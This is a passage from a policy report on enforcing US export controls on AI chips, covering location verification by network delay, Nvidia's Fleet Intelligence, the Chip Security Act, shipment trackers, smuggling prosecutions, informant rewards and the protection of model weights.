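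This calibration makes the estimates more precise but less certain than those based on the physical limit. About one observation in 20 lies beyond the calibrated distance, and a smuggler with a private fibre line could get faster replies than the calibration assumes. Regulators could use the speed of light to rule out that a chip is in China, and the calibrated distances to check whether it is roughly where its owner says.

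Published estimates of accuracy vary widely. An earlier report, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives a range from about 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method and the network. The implementation plan cites work by Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz, who achieved a median error of under 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks drawn from a network of 3,500 computers. Peiyao Sheng and colleagues reached a similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks.

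With a median error of 100 km, half of the estimates were off by more than that. Results may also be worse on networks in Southeast Asia than on those in Europe or the United States, and the plan says regulators would have to test the accuracy in each permitted country. Singapore and Johor are far enough from China that large errors would not matter. Taiwan is harder because the strait separating it from the mainland is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest, which adds just 1.3 milliseconds to a round trip. The plan recommends placing landmarks especially densely there and in South Korea.

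IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about the price of three eight-chip servers. The cost is low because regulators could rent existing computers as landmarks and would not have to add hardware to the chips. Investigating suspicious results would probably cost much more than collecting them.

### Why satellite positioning suits chips badly

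Satellite positioning is much more precise. According to IAPS, a GPS receiver can usually find its position to within 3 to 100 metres. But it needs a clear signal from several satellites, which it may not get inside a data centre. The owner would have to install an antenna outside and connect it to the servers.

The larger problem is that the receiver calculates and reports its own position, so the verifier has to trust both the receiver and the signals that reach it. IAPS says that equipment costing about $200 can fake GPS signals. Ships that broadcast false positions exploit a similar weakness. An internet address is no better as evidence, since a company can make its traffic appear to come from another country by routing it through a computer there.

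Europe's Galileo satellites now offer authenticated signals, which are harder to forge. The implementation plan suggests using them alongside delay measurements at sites near a border. But a genuine signal shows only where the antenna is, so a smuggler could leave the antenna in Malaysia and send the chip to China. A timed and signed reply gives a less precise location but is tied to the chip itself.

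### Keys, landmarks and network paths

A signature ties a response to a particular chip only while that chip's key stays secret. If a smuggler extracts the key, an ordinary computer in Johor can sign the landmark's messages while the chip runs in Shenzhen, and both the timing and the signature will pass the check. Hiding 2,000 chips would normally require 2,000 keys, which makes the attack expensive if extracting each one takes skilled work. A design flaw that exposed every key in the same way would make it cheap. Inspectors could still notice during a visit that the machine sending the responses is not the one on the list.

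Hardware fingerprints could provide a second proof of a chip's identity. No two chips are physically identical, and tiny differences can affect their timing or electrical behaviour. A manufacturer could measure these effects before export, and a verifier could later ask for the same measurements. An impostor who copied a chip's key would then also have to reproduce its physical characteristics.

Small tests cannot establish that fingerprints are unique. Suppose researchers measure 50 chips, which gives 1,225 pairs, and never confuse any two. Even if the pairs were independent, the true rate of confusion could still be about 0.25 per cent. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, each chip might then have about 250 lookalikes. Researchers would also have to show that a fingerprint survives heat, ageing and software updates, or honest owners' chips would start to fail the check.

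A smuggler could instead attack the landmarks. If a single server in Singapore can confirm the location of every chip in Johor, bribing one administrator could be enough to falsify the results. Regulators can reduce this risk by requiring several landmarks, run by different companies, to agree. *Location Verification for AI Chips* reports that Sheng and colleagues designed a method that still works when some of the landmarks are dishonest.

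Manipulating the network path gives a smuggler little help. Sending traffic through another computer or adding a pause slows the reply, which makes the chip appear farther from the landmark. Such delays might distort a calibrated estimate or hide an exact address, but they cannot make a chip in Shenzhen reply to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds. A private fibre line would be faster than the public internet, but the reply would still take at least 26 milliseconds. If the method only has to show that a chip in Johor is not in China, it is therefore hard to fool without the key or control of the landmarks.

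### Chips that do not answer

A smuggler can avoid the check by taking a chip to China and never connecting it to a landmark. The main warning sign is then a missing response, but this has many innocent causes. Chips break, sit in storage or lose power, and company firewalls block outside messages of this kind by default.

Silence from a group of chips is easier to interpret than silence from one. Suppose a cloud company has 2,000 chips, and 1 per cent of working chips are silent at any time for innocent reasons, so about 20 silent chips would be normal. If the company sells 200 chips to a smuggler, the number rises to about 218, which is enough to warrant an inquiry. If it sells ten, the number rises to about 30, which could also happen in a week with network trouble. Monitoring every chip is much better at finding large losses than visiting once a year, but small losses can still be mistaken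 for faults.

The check also cannot locate a chip in a crate or warehouse. Most smuggled servers leave for China before anyone installs them, so they might never respond to a landmark. Trackers in the packaging may cover part of this gap. Regulators could also set a deadline, for example by requiring every chip to respond within 30 days of delivery unless the buyer has reported a delay. Owners would have to report resales and retired machines as well, or the list of chips that should respond would soon be out of date.

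The Super Micro case shows how much a deadline might help. The alleged $510 million diversion ended in mid-May 2025. A 30-day deadline would have expired by mid-June, well before Super Micro's August audit, and could have prevented further sales. The buyer spent $2.5 billion over two years, enough for about 350 servers a month at $300,000 each. A company that diverted everything it bought at that pace would get about 700 servers instead of 8,300 if Nvidia's partners stopped supplying it after two months.

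Cutting off supply could deter an established cloud company, which would lose its future deliveries, more than a shell company that plans a single large order. Sellers would therefore have to keep unfamiliar buyers' orders small until their first chips had responded to location checks for a while. IAPS expects the checks to discourage most smugglers from trying to fake a location. Nobody has yet measured whether the checks reduce smuggling, and the difficulty of faking a location may not deter a smuggler who only has to stop a chip from responding.

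Even a perfect system of location checks would leave remote access untouched, because a rented server does not move.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own monitoring software in December 2025, describing it as "an opt-in, customer-installed service" for tracking the use and faults of AI chips. It became generally available in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a small program on each server, and it sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The customer can see which chips are overheating, using too much power or returning errors, and where each chip is. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia had developed a way to estimate location from data about the chip and from network delays.

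Two limits made the software weak against smugglers. Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that a dishonest operator could decline to install it. Nvidia's technical guide *RPM Installation* also says that Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on the Blackwell generation and newer ones. It can monitor the earlier Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but without cryptographic proof of each chip's identity.

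Nvidia began to make the software compulsory in 2026. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that Nvidia first told cloud providers in Southeast Asia that they would have to enrol to become official partners, who get preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" outside the United States. These are specialist cloud companies that rent out AI chips, and Megaspeed was one of them. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

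That number is small for this market. At $300,000 for an eight-chip server, the buyer in the Super Micro case could have bought about 67,000 chips with its $2.5 billion. Many of the chips already enrolled probably belong to companies that joined voluntarily, which a smuggler is unlikely to have done. The new requirement targets more relevant customers, but it does not cover resellers or companies that buy chips for their own use. A smuggler who planned to pose as a cloud company could pose as one of those instead.

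### Who sees the data and what follows a failed check

Reports differ on how much Nvidia knows about where its chips are. Jacobs writes that Nvidia can tell when chips appear in places where US rules do not permit them. Tom's Hardware says that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. Stanciuc explains that customers can use the records to prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. None of this gives the government live data.

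BIS would learn much more from a live feed than from records requested months later. It could compare the chips that were not answering with loan documents, repair requests and customs data while a shipment was still in transit. Customers would have good reason to worry about sharing data on power and use, which can reveal how busy a company is, but BIS does not need that data to enforce export controls. A list of serial numbers with each chip's country and the date of its last valid answer would be enough.

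It is also unclear how an audit would establish a chip's location. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave neither a start date for the requirement nor the exact method of checking locations. The method matters because the customer controls the server on which the program runs. If the program only reports an internet address, a dishonest customer can change it. Timing signed replies from independent landmarks would be harder to cheat. Because replies can't travel faster than light, the customer would have to steal the signing key to make a chip appear closer to a landmark than it is.

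TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty for customers who fail a location check, although it plans to keep inspecting their sites. The software cannot switch off a chip, so Nvidia's strongest sanction would be to stop selling to the customer, which would cost it revenue. This gives Nvidia the same conflict of interest as an exporter that chooses its own auditor, so BIS should be able to see failed checks without waiting for Nvidia to report them.

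An outside test would show how well the system detects diversion, but not whether it deters smugglers. With an honest customer's agreement, BIS could move 20 enrolled chips from Johor to another country and disconnect 20 more, without telling the people who monitor the data. It could then record how many moves they noticed, how long they took to notice them, and whether anyone acted.

### Nvidia's account of its own monitoring

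Nvidia announced the requirement one day before Jensen Huang was due to answer questions from three House committees in private, and three days before his public testimony to the Senate. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that Nvidia also created posts for a chief compliance officer, a chief security officer and a vice-president of global intelligence and national security.

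Huang presented the changes as an expansion of existing safeguards and called national security one of the company's "core priorities". According to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*, his prepared testimony described Fleet Intelligence as a way to help detect and prevent diversion. The timing suggests that Nvidia wanted something to show legislators, but the software was a year old by then and the requirement in Southeast Asia came earlier. Pressure from Congress probably affected when Nvidia acted and how far it went.

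Huang's statements about Megaspeed show why outsiders should be able to check the records. Earlier in 2026, he said of Megaspeed's Nvidia chips that "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware. At the Senate hearing, he said Nvidia's general counsel had stopped sales to Megaspeed after some inspections were blocked, The Korea Times reports. He also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still investigating. These statements may not conflict, since Nvidia may have counted the chips at another time. Signed and dated replies from each chip would have settled much of the question, and a refusal to provide them would have been visible at once.

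### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering whether to require such checks by law. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the proposal gained support in July, when the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, the same month prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges.

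Supporters then tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version for the House defence bill in June. The bill that the House passed had no comparable chip restrictions, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. In November, The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) that the Senate's version did include the Act, although the White House had not endorsed it.

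On 3 December, shortly before Huang testified, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include the Act in the final defence bill. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reports that he was the last legislator whose consent the sponsors needed. This makes passage likely, but as of early December 2026 both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it.

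Huizenga's text would give the Commerce Department 210 days from enactment to report on suitable methods, 270 days to propose rules and a year to issue final ones. If the president signed such a text in December 2026, the rules might not apply until December 2027. They would cover data-centre AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country after that. Chips already abroad would be affected only when companies re-exported or transferred them, so most could stay unmonitored for years.

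The text lists delay-based checks but does not require them. It also lists periodic inspections and statements from American-controlled operators that all their chips are accounted for. The Commerce Department could choose different methods for different countries and buyers. This flexibility is sensible where a trusted company already keeps close control of its machines, but a lenient department could satisfy the law with more of the paperwork and site visits that have failed before.

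The department could also keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip, and require sellers and owners to supply the information. This provision may matter more than the choice of method, because it would create the register that location checks depend on. If a check failed to confirm that a chip was in a permitted place, the rules could require the company to tell BIS after a reasonable time for repairs. Commerce would later have to estimate the cost of defeating the checks on a large scale, which would help show whether they were likely to deter anyone.

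The Act's supporters argue that the United States cannot enforce its controls without knowing where the chips are. Senator Elizabeth Warren said "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argues that smuggling has helped Chinese AI companies and that the Act would protect American technology and jobs, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Location checks should also appeal to sellers, because if BIS could tell which chips stayed in Malaysia, it could refuse individual buyers instead of restricting the whole country. Huizenga's text calls for Commerce to consider looser export rules for chips with reliable checks.

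### Chipmakers, China and backdoors

The Business Times reports that an industry group that includes Nvidia had said chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. Nvidia now promotes its own software for locating chips, which is hard to reconcile with doubts about feasibility. The objection that a secure system is untested is fairer, because estimating where a cooperative customer's chips are is much easier than catching a customer who lies. *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) notes that the Act could also bring Nvidia new compliance costs and reporting duties.

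Nvidia has argued more forcefully against remote control of its chips. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports that Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them. This is a strong argument against a kill switch, since one stolen password could stop thousands of chips in hospitals, banks or government offices.

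A delay-based check requires much less. The chip signs a number and sends it back, which gives the landmark no control over what the chip computes. Huizenga's text also specifies that the Act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a mechanism that confines chips to a certain area, or any physical change to hardware. Nvidia's objection therefore doesn't fit the proposal before Congress well.

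The suspicion that tracking could lead to control has some basis, however. IAPS discusses how regulators might lock or slow down chips that fail a location check, and the implementation plan suggests that this would give owners a strong reason to comply. Huizenga's text allows the department to require better methods after later reviews. It neither directs the department to require a kill switch nor expressly forbids one. Any program that runs on a server and accepts messages from outside also gives attackers a new target, even if its designers have good intentions.

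Chinese officials have made similar accusations. They questioned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its chips and warned it against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", Vietnam Star reports. China has an interest in opposing a system that would expose smuggling, but its lawful buyers also have a reasonable concern, because they would be relying on hardware from a rival country whose politicians openly discuss tracking it. If these buyers trust American chips less, they may buy more Chinese ones, and Nvidia would lose sales even if tracking stopped no smuggling.

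The program that customers install for Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is open source, which could answer part of this concern. Buyers can check what it collects and confirm that it contains no command to disable a chip. Outsiders have a harder time inspecting the software built into the chip, where the secret key and the signing function have to be. An independent laboratory that both sellers and foreign buyers trusted could examine that software, but the United States and China would probably struggle to agree on one.

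## Tracking shipments and seizing them

A server stays switched off from the time it leaves the factory until someone installs it, so a location check cannot find it in transit. Investigators can instead hide a tracker in the crate, ask customs officers to stop it, or rely on someone in the trade to tell them where it is going.

### How servers travel

AI servers travel by lorry from the factory to an airport or port, then by plane or in a shipping container. A full rack is as big as a refrigerator, but an ordinary server with eight H100 chips weighs only about 170 kilograms in its packaging. If air freight costs $5 a kilogram, flying one across the Pacific costs $850, a tiny fraction of its price.

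In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. According to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*, one of his purchase orders was for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, or $282,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,060 servers. They would weigh about 180 tonnes, which two large cargo planes could carry. Over the two years the scheme allegedly lasted, that would be about ten servers a week.

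Smugglers can make the cargo smaller still by shipping only the baseboard, a panel that holds eight connected chips, without the server's case, power supplies and ordinary processors. The Wire China describes a Texas smuggler's $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards, which hold 2,400 chips in total.

Random searches are unlikely to find cargo this compact. Suppose an airport handles 100,000 shipments of electronics a year and 100 of them contain diverted servers. If customs officers open 1,000 at random, they will find one diverted shipment on average. But if sales records and declared weights help them pick out 5,000 suspicious shipments that include 60 of the 100, opening 1,000 of those will find about 12. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why knowing which crates to open can matter more than the number of officers. X-rays can expose servers declared as tea, but they are less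 useful if the papers describe the cargo as other computer equipment.

Patrols help even less, because a lorry carrying smuggled servers looks like any other lorry and warships cannot stop air cargo.

### Hidden trackers

In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed trackers in some shipments of AI chips that they thought were likely to be diverted. The report, republished as The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), relied on two people with direct knowledge of the tactic. Five others in the server trade also knew of trackers in shipments from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro. The authorities used them only in selected shipments already under investigation. BIS was typically involved, and Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI sometimes took part.

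American investigators have tracked other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts, in this way for decades. Reuters could not establish how often they had done so with chips. Dell said it knew of no such government initiative, and Nvidia said it does not install secret trackers in its products.

One shipment of Dell servers in 2024 had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. A smuggler who found a large tracker might have stopped looking, although Reuters does not say whether investigators intended this. A tracker in the packaging is lost if smugglers repack the goods, as they allegedly did in the Super Micro case. A tracker inside a server can still follow it after repacking, but someone has to open the machine to install it. The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments* adds that investigators sometimes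 had a court order or the help of a company that was not under suspicion, and sometimes acted without the companies' knowledge.

Before Reuters published its report, some suspects already knew that the authorities might be following them, and they searched their cargo for trackers instead of giving up the trade. Court papers in a California case show that one conspirator told another to check a shipment of servers from the Taiwanese manufacturer Quanta for trackers, The Decoder reports. The US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested* names the defendants as Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran ALX Solutions and face up to 20 years in prison. One of Reuters' sources had also seen videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Super Micro servers.

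Smugglers who know that investigators use trackers can search for them. Suppose investigators put trackers in 5 per cent of smuggled crates, and a careful search finds four out of five. Searching every crate then reduces the chance that a crate ships with an unnoticed tracker from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. A smuggler who finds a tracker learns that they are under investigation and can abandon the crate, while one who finds none has more reason to feel safe than before the search.

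Publicity can still deter people who cannot search properly. Opening servers takes time and skilled staff, and each person who helps is another possible witness. But a 5 per cent chance of being tracked is well below the 20 per cent that would make a smuggler give up in the earlier example with a moderate penalty. Nobody has published evidence on how many smugglers stopped because of the trackers. The better-supported benefit is that trackers can help investigators build cases, as Reuters' sources said. A tracker may lead agents to a warehouse or freight company they did not know about, and they can use its record to show that the declared destination was false.

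A tracker does not stop the cargo. If tracked servers move from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen before anyone acts, investigators have evidence against the exporter but no way to recover the servers.

### Who may stop a shipment

US officers can detain and seize goods before they leave the United States. They detained some of the equipment in the Texas investigation, known as Operation Gatekeeper. One defendant allegedly discussed what story his company could tell to get it back, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. But a server shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia never passes through a US port, and US officers can't search it abroad without help from local authorities, who act under their own laws.

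| Place | What the authorities can act on | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Fraud and false declarations | The government does not enforce US export controls |
| Malaysia | False declarations and, since July 2025, exports of American AI chips without a permit | Companies need no licence to import the chips |
| Taiwan | Forged documents, breach of trust and violations of its own export rules | Taiwan has not matched US restrictions on sales of AI chips to China |

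Singapore's approach depends on showing that someone lied. In February 2025, its prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would use the machines. Under Malaysia's permit rule, officers can stop American chips that lack a permit without first proving that the exporter deceived anyone. They still have to recognise the chips, which is difficult if the exporter has described them as something else.

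Taiwan made its first arrests for smuggling AI chips in May 2026. Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026) reports that prosecutors relied on the ordinary crime of document forgery, and that Taiwan, like other Asian governments, has long been reluctant to copy the US restrictions. Clubic's *Nvidia GPU : Taïwan lance sa première grande offensive contre la contrebande IA* reports that the prosecutors said they opened the case without coordinating with Washington. This suggests that a government can have its own reasons to act against smuggling, such as protecting its reputation as a supplier.

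These differences let smugglers look for the country whose laws hinder them least. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan authorities arrest three on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips to China* attributes new routes to crackdowns in Singapore and Malaysia, and notes that the Taiwan case was the first to reveal Japan as a stop on the way to China. This is consistent with smugglers changing routes to avoid enforcement, but the route through Japan may have been in use before anyone discovered it.

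Once the chips reach China, no government that wants them back can seize them.

### Three smuggling cases

The cases differ in how much the authorities stopped. The last column gives the evidence that has become public, which may not be what first led investigators to the suspects.

| Case | Alleged scale | Stopped | Reached China | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper, 2025 | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | More than $50 million in chips and cash seized | About $50 million | Bank transfers, false papers and relabelled goods |
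| Taiwan, August 2026 | 130 servers | 56 servers | 74 servers | Irregularities noticed by customs officers |
| Greg Lui, October 2026 | More than $300 million | No seizure announced | More than $300 million | Bank records, a packing list and an email |

In Operation Gatekeeper, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reports that they had bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina but had paid only about $53 million. Prosecutors estimate that chips worth about $50 million reached China. In KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), the chief prosecutor said the authorities had kept about $100 million more from going overseas.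 Much of that $100 million was probably chips that Hsu had ordered but not yet paid for, so the operation prevented more exports than its seizures suggest.

The payments were easier to trace than the chips. Hao Global had almost no assets and funded its purchases with more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. In January 2025, Fortune Global wired it $1.5 million, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on the order for 300 baseboards, The Wire China reports. A seller or bank that saw both payments would have had good reason to ask who the real buyer was. As of May 2026, authorities had not publicly accused any server maker of wrongdoing in the smuggling cases, according to Taipei Times.

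Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, face charges in the investigation. Prosecutors allege that Gong's workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN", and that the shipping papers described the chips as generic computer parts. They also allege that Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Chinese technology company, recruited people to inspect the relabelled chips and agreed to tell them not to mention China.

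The Taiwanese case began when Flying Tiger Tech, a Taiwanese trading company, ordered 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, supposedly for a rented site in Taiwan. The company had joined Super Micro's list of approved buyers and placed the order through a distributor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* reports that the first 74 servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, eight through Japan and Hong Kong, and 16 directly. Customs officers then noticed irregularities in an export of 56 servers to a company in Japan and stopped it, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan indicts nine over alleged illegal export of AI servers to China*.

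This is the clearest success for a border check among the three cases, but it came after more than half of the order had gone. The case also doesn't show that Taiwan catches 43 per cent of smuggled servers, because a scheme enters the public record only if somebody discovers it. The 16 servers that went straight to China are troubling because no transit country could have stopped them and the destination on their route should have been a warning.

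Eight of the nine defendants face charges of breach of trust and forgery, and the ninth is accused of taking money from a distributor. The defendants include a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, whom prosecutors call a key figure in releasing the chips, and two former Super Micro employees. Super Micro says its cooperation with the authorities led to those two arrests.

Lui's case shows how late enforcement can come. Prosecutors allege that he gave manufacturers false papers naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where American exporters could send the chips without a licence. He then allegedly had freight forwarders ship the servers on to China. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) quotes an FBI official who says the Chinese government was the buyer. The alleged smuggling took place in 2023 and 2024, but the FBI did not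 arrest Lui until October 2026.

The indictment traces the 27 servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur through a packing list. Soon afterwards, one of Lui's alleged partners told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Malaysia did not yet require a permit to export American AI chips, which may explain why the partner put this in writing. If BIS had received the email promptly, it might have stopped later purchases, since Lui's company allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024.

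### Maximum penalties and likely ones

| Defendant | Position in the case | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Hao Hsu | Pleaded guilty | 10 years in prison |
| Hao Global | Pleaded guilty | A fine of twice the gross gain, and probation |
| Fanyue Gong | Charged in 2025 | 10 years |
| Benlin Yuan | Charged in 2025 | 20 years and a $1 million fine |
| Greg Lui | Indicted in 2026 | 20 years for conspiracy, 20 for money laundering and 10 for smuggling |

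Prosecutors in Taiwan are seeking the maximum sentence of five years for four of the defendants, according to PBS. TaiwanPlus' *Nvidia Manager Among Nine Indicted Over China Chip Sales* puts the longest sentence sought at six years. Both terms are much shorter than the American maximum for conspiracy.

Maximum sentences are a poor guide to what judges will impose. Clough (2026), in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, reports that a federal court in California sentenced a defendant in June to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China. Defense lawyers in other smuggling cases would likely cite this sentence, though one case cannot show what smugglers usually receive, and the judge may have had good reasons for leniency.

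After Lui's arrest, an Nvidia spokesperson called smuggling "a losing proposition, legally, economically, and technically", according to Cybernews' *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China*. That may prove true for Lui, but it is less convincing for the trade as a whole, because the indictment describes a business that kept selling for about two years before anyone was penalized.

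### Paying informants

Smuggling servers takes more people than hiding a tracker does. Prosecutors in Operation Gatekeeper describe buyers, warehouse workers, inspectors and employees of a logistics company, any of whom could have told the authorities what was in the boxes and when they would ship.

Smugglers also have to recruit partners, and anyone who declines an offer could report it. In another American case, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two US Citizens Charged*, a defendant drafted a message seeking partners to find customers or act as a "pass through" for buyers in China. The draft acknowledged that China was a banned destination and promised millions of dollars in profit on each order.

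The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill proposed by Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner in 2025, would have BIS pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines it collects because of their information. It would also protect them from retaliation at work. The bill is modelled on the reward programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets.

BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal sale, so an order like Lui's for $7.6 million could lead to a fine of about $15 million. An informant would then receive a reward of between $1.5 million and $4.6 million. Matching that reward for every packer and driver would be expensive for a smuggler.

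Suppose 20 people know about a scheme, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent. If rewards raise each person's chance to 3 per cent, the combined chance rises to about 46 per cent. Random searches would have to become far more common to have the same effect. In the airport example, opening 1,000 crates a year gave each smuggled shipment only a 1 per cent chance of discovery, while a good tip could lead officers straight to the right crate.

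Smugglers also can't avoid tips as easily as customs checks by changing route. A smuggler who moves from Malaysia to Indonesia escapes the Malaysian customs officers, but the packers and bookkeepers still know about the trade, and the new route may require more of them. The smuggler can involve fewer people or rely on relatives, but that makes it harder to handle large volumes. Because the smuggler can't be sure who might talk, the threat remains even when nobody has reported anything.

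But BIS would have to act on the tips quickly. If only one report in four led to a penalty, the 46 per cent chance of being reported would mean about an 11 per cent chance of being penalised, too low to deter the smuggler in the moderate-penalty example. Rewards would also attract mistaken reports and accusations from business rivals, and an agency with few investigators could spend much of its time sorting through them.

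Paying informants out of fines could also leave a worker who reports a shell company with no reward. Hao Global, for example, had almost nothing that BIS could collect. Workers would have the most incentive to report server makers, cloud companies and large freight forwarders, which can pay fines. Congress could extend that incentive to shell companies by also giving informants a share of the value of any chips the government seizes. That would reward people for reporting a shipment while it could still be stopped.

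## Monitoring model weights and rented computing power

Monitoring has to take place at the computers that store model weights and at the companies that rent out chips, because customs officers cannot intercept a copied model or rented computing power as they can a crate of servers. Model weights are a file, so a thief can send a copy over a network while the original stays in place. Rented chips do not travel, and only the customer's data and results cross the border.

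### How long it takes to copy a model

A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights), each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of the connection gives the time needed to copy it. A thief could shrink the file to half a terabyte by storing each parameter in half a byte, which usually makes the model slightly worse.

| Route | Speed | Time for 2 terabytes | Time for half a terabyte |
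|---|---|---|---|
| Good office connection | 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Fast link | 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Very fast data-centre link | 100 gigabits per second | 2.7 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Portable drive | 1 gigabyte per second | 33 minutes | 8 minutes |

A 2-terabyte portable drive fits in a shirt pocket. A customs officer who found one could not tell that it held stolen model weights if the thief had encrypted them. Seizing the drive might achieve nothing, because there could be other copies.

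### Guarding the weights

The size of the file helps the developer prevent theft, because a company selling access to a model mostly sends out text, which takes up little space. A token is a word or part of one and takes up about four bytes, so a data centre that produces a million tokens a second sends out about 4 megabytes a second. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at that rate, copying 2 terabytes would use the whole connection for almost six days, and customers would notice. A thief who hid the file in 1 per cent of the traffic would need about 19 months, or nearly five months for the compressed version. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced early limits of this kind in May 2025, along with a rule that two people must approve access to the weights.

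A cap does not stop someone who is allowed to move the weights. Developers copy them to new data centres and sometimes give them to partners. In 2023, Meta let approved researchers download the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them to a public file-sharing network.

Developers can limit which employees have access to the weights, ban portable drives, and log who copied which files and when. The logs help only if someone reads them in time. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to prosecutors, he pasted confidential text into a notes program, saved it as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, starting in May 2022. Google didn't notice his uploads until December 2023.

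The Ding case shows that an insider can evade monitoring for a long time by taking small files. Ding took information about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them, so the case does not prove that anyone has stolen a leading model's weights. A 2-terabyte file of weights is much harder to smuggle out this way, so caps on outgoing data protect weights better than they protect chip designs or training methods. Logs and the risk of prison may deter an employee, but they are less likely to deter a foreign intelligence service that breaks in from abroad.

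### The US control on exporting weights

For a few months in 2025, the United States planned to treat weights somewhat like chips. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the weights of advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that the control covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination unless an exception applied. BIS would have presumed approval for 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and refusal for other countries. The control would also have covered some weights that companies produced abroad with American technology.

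Training a model of that size takes a lot of hardware. If an H100 performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations. The control therefore applied to few developers, who would have been easy to identify.

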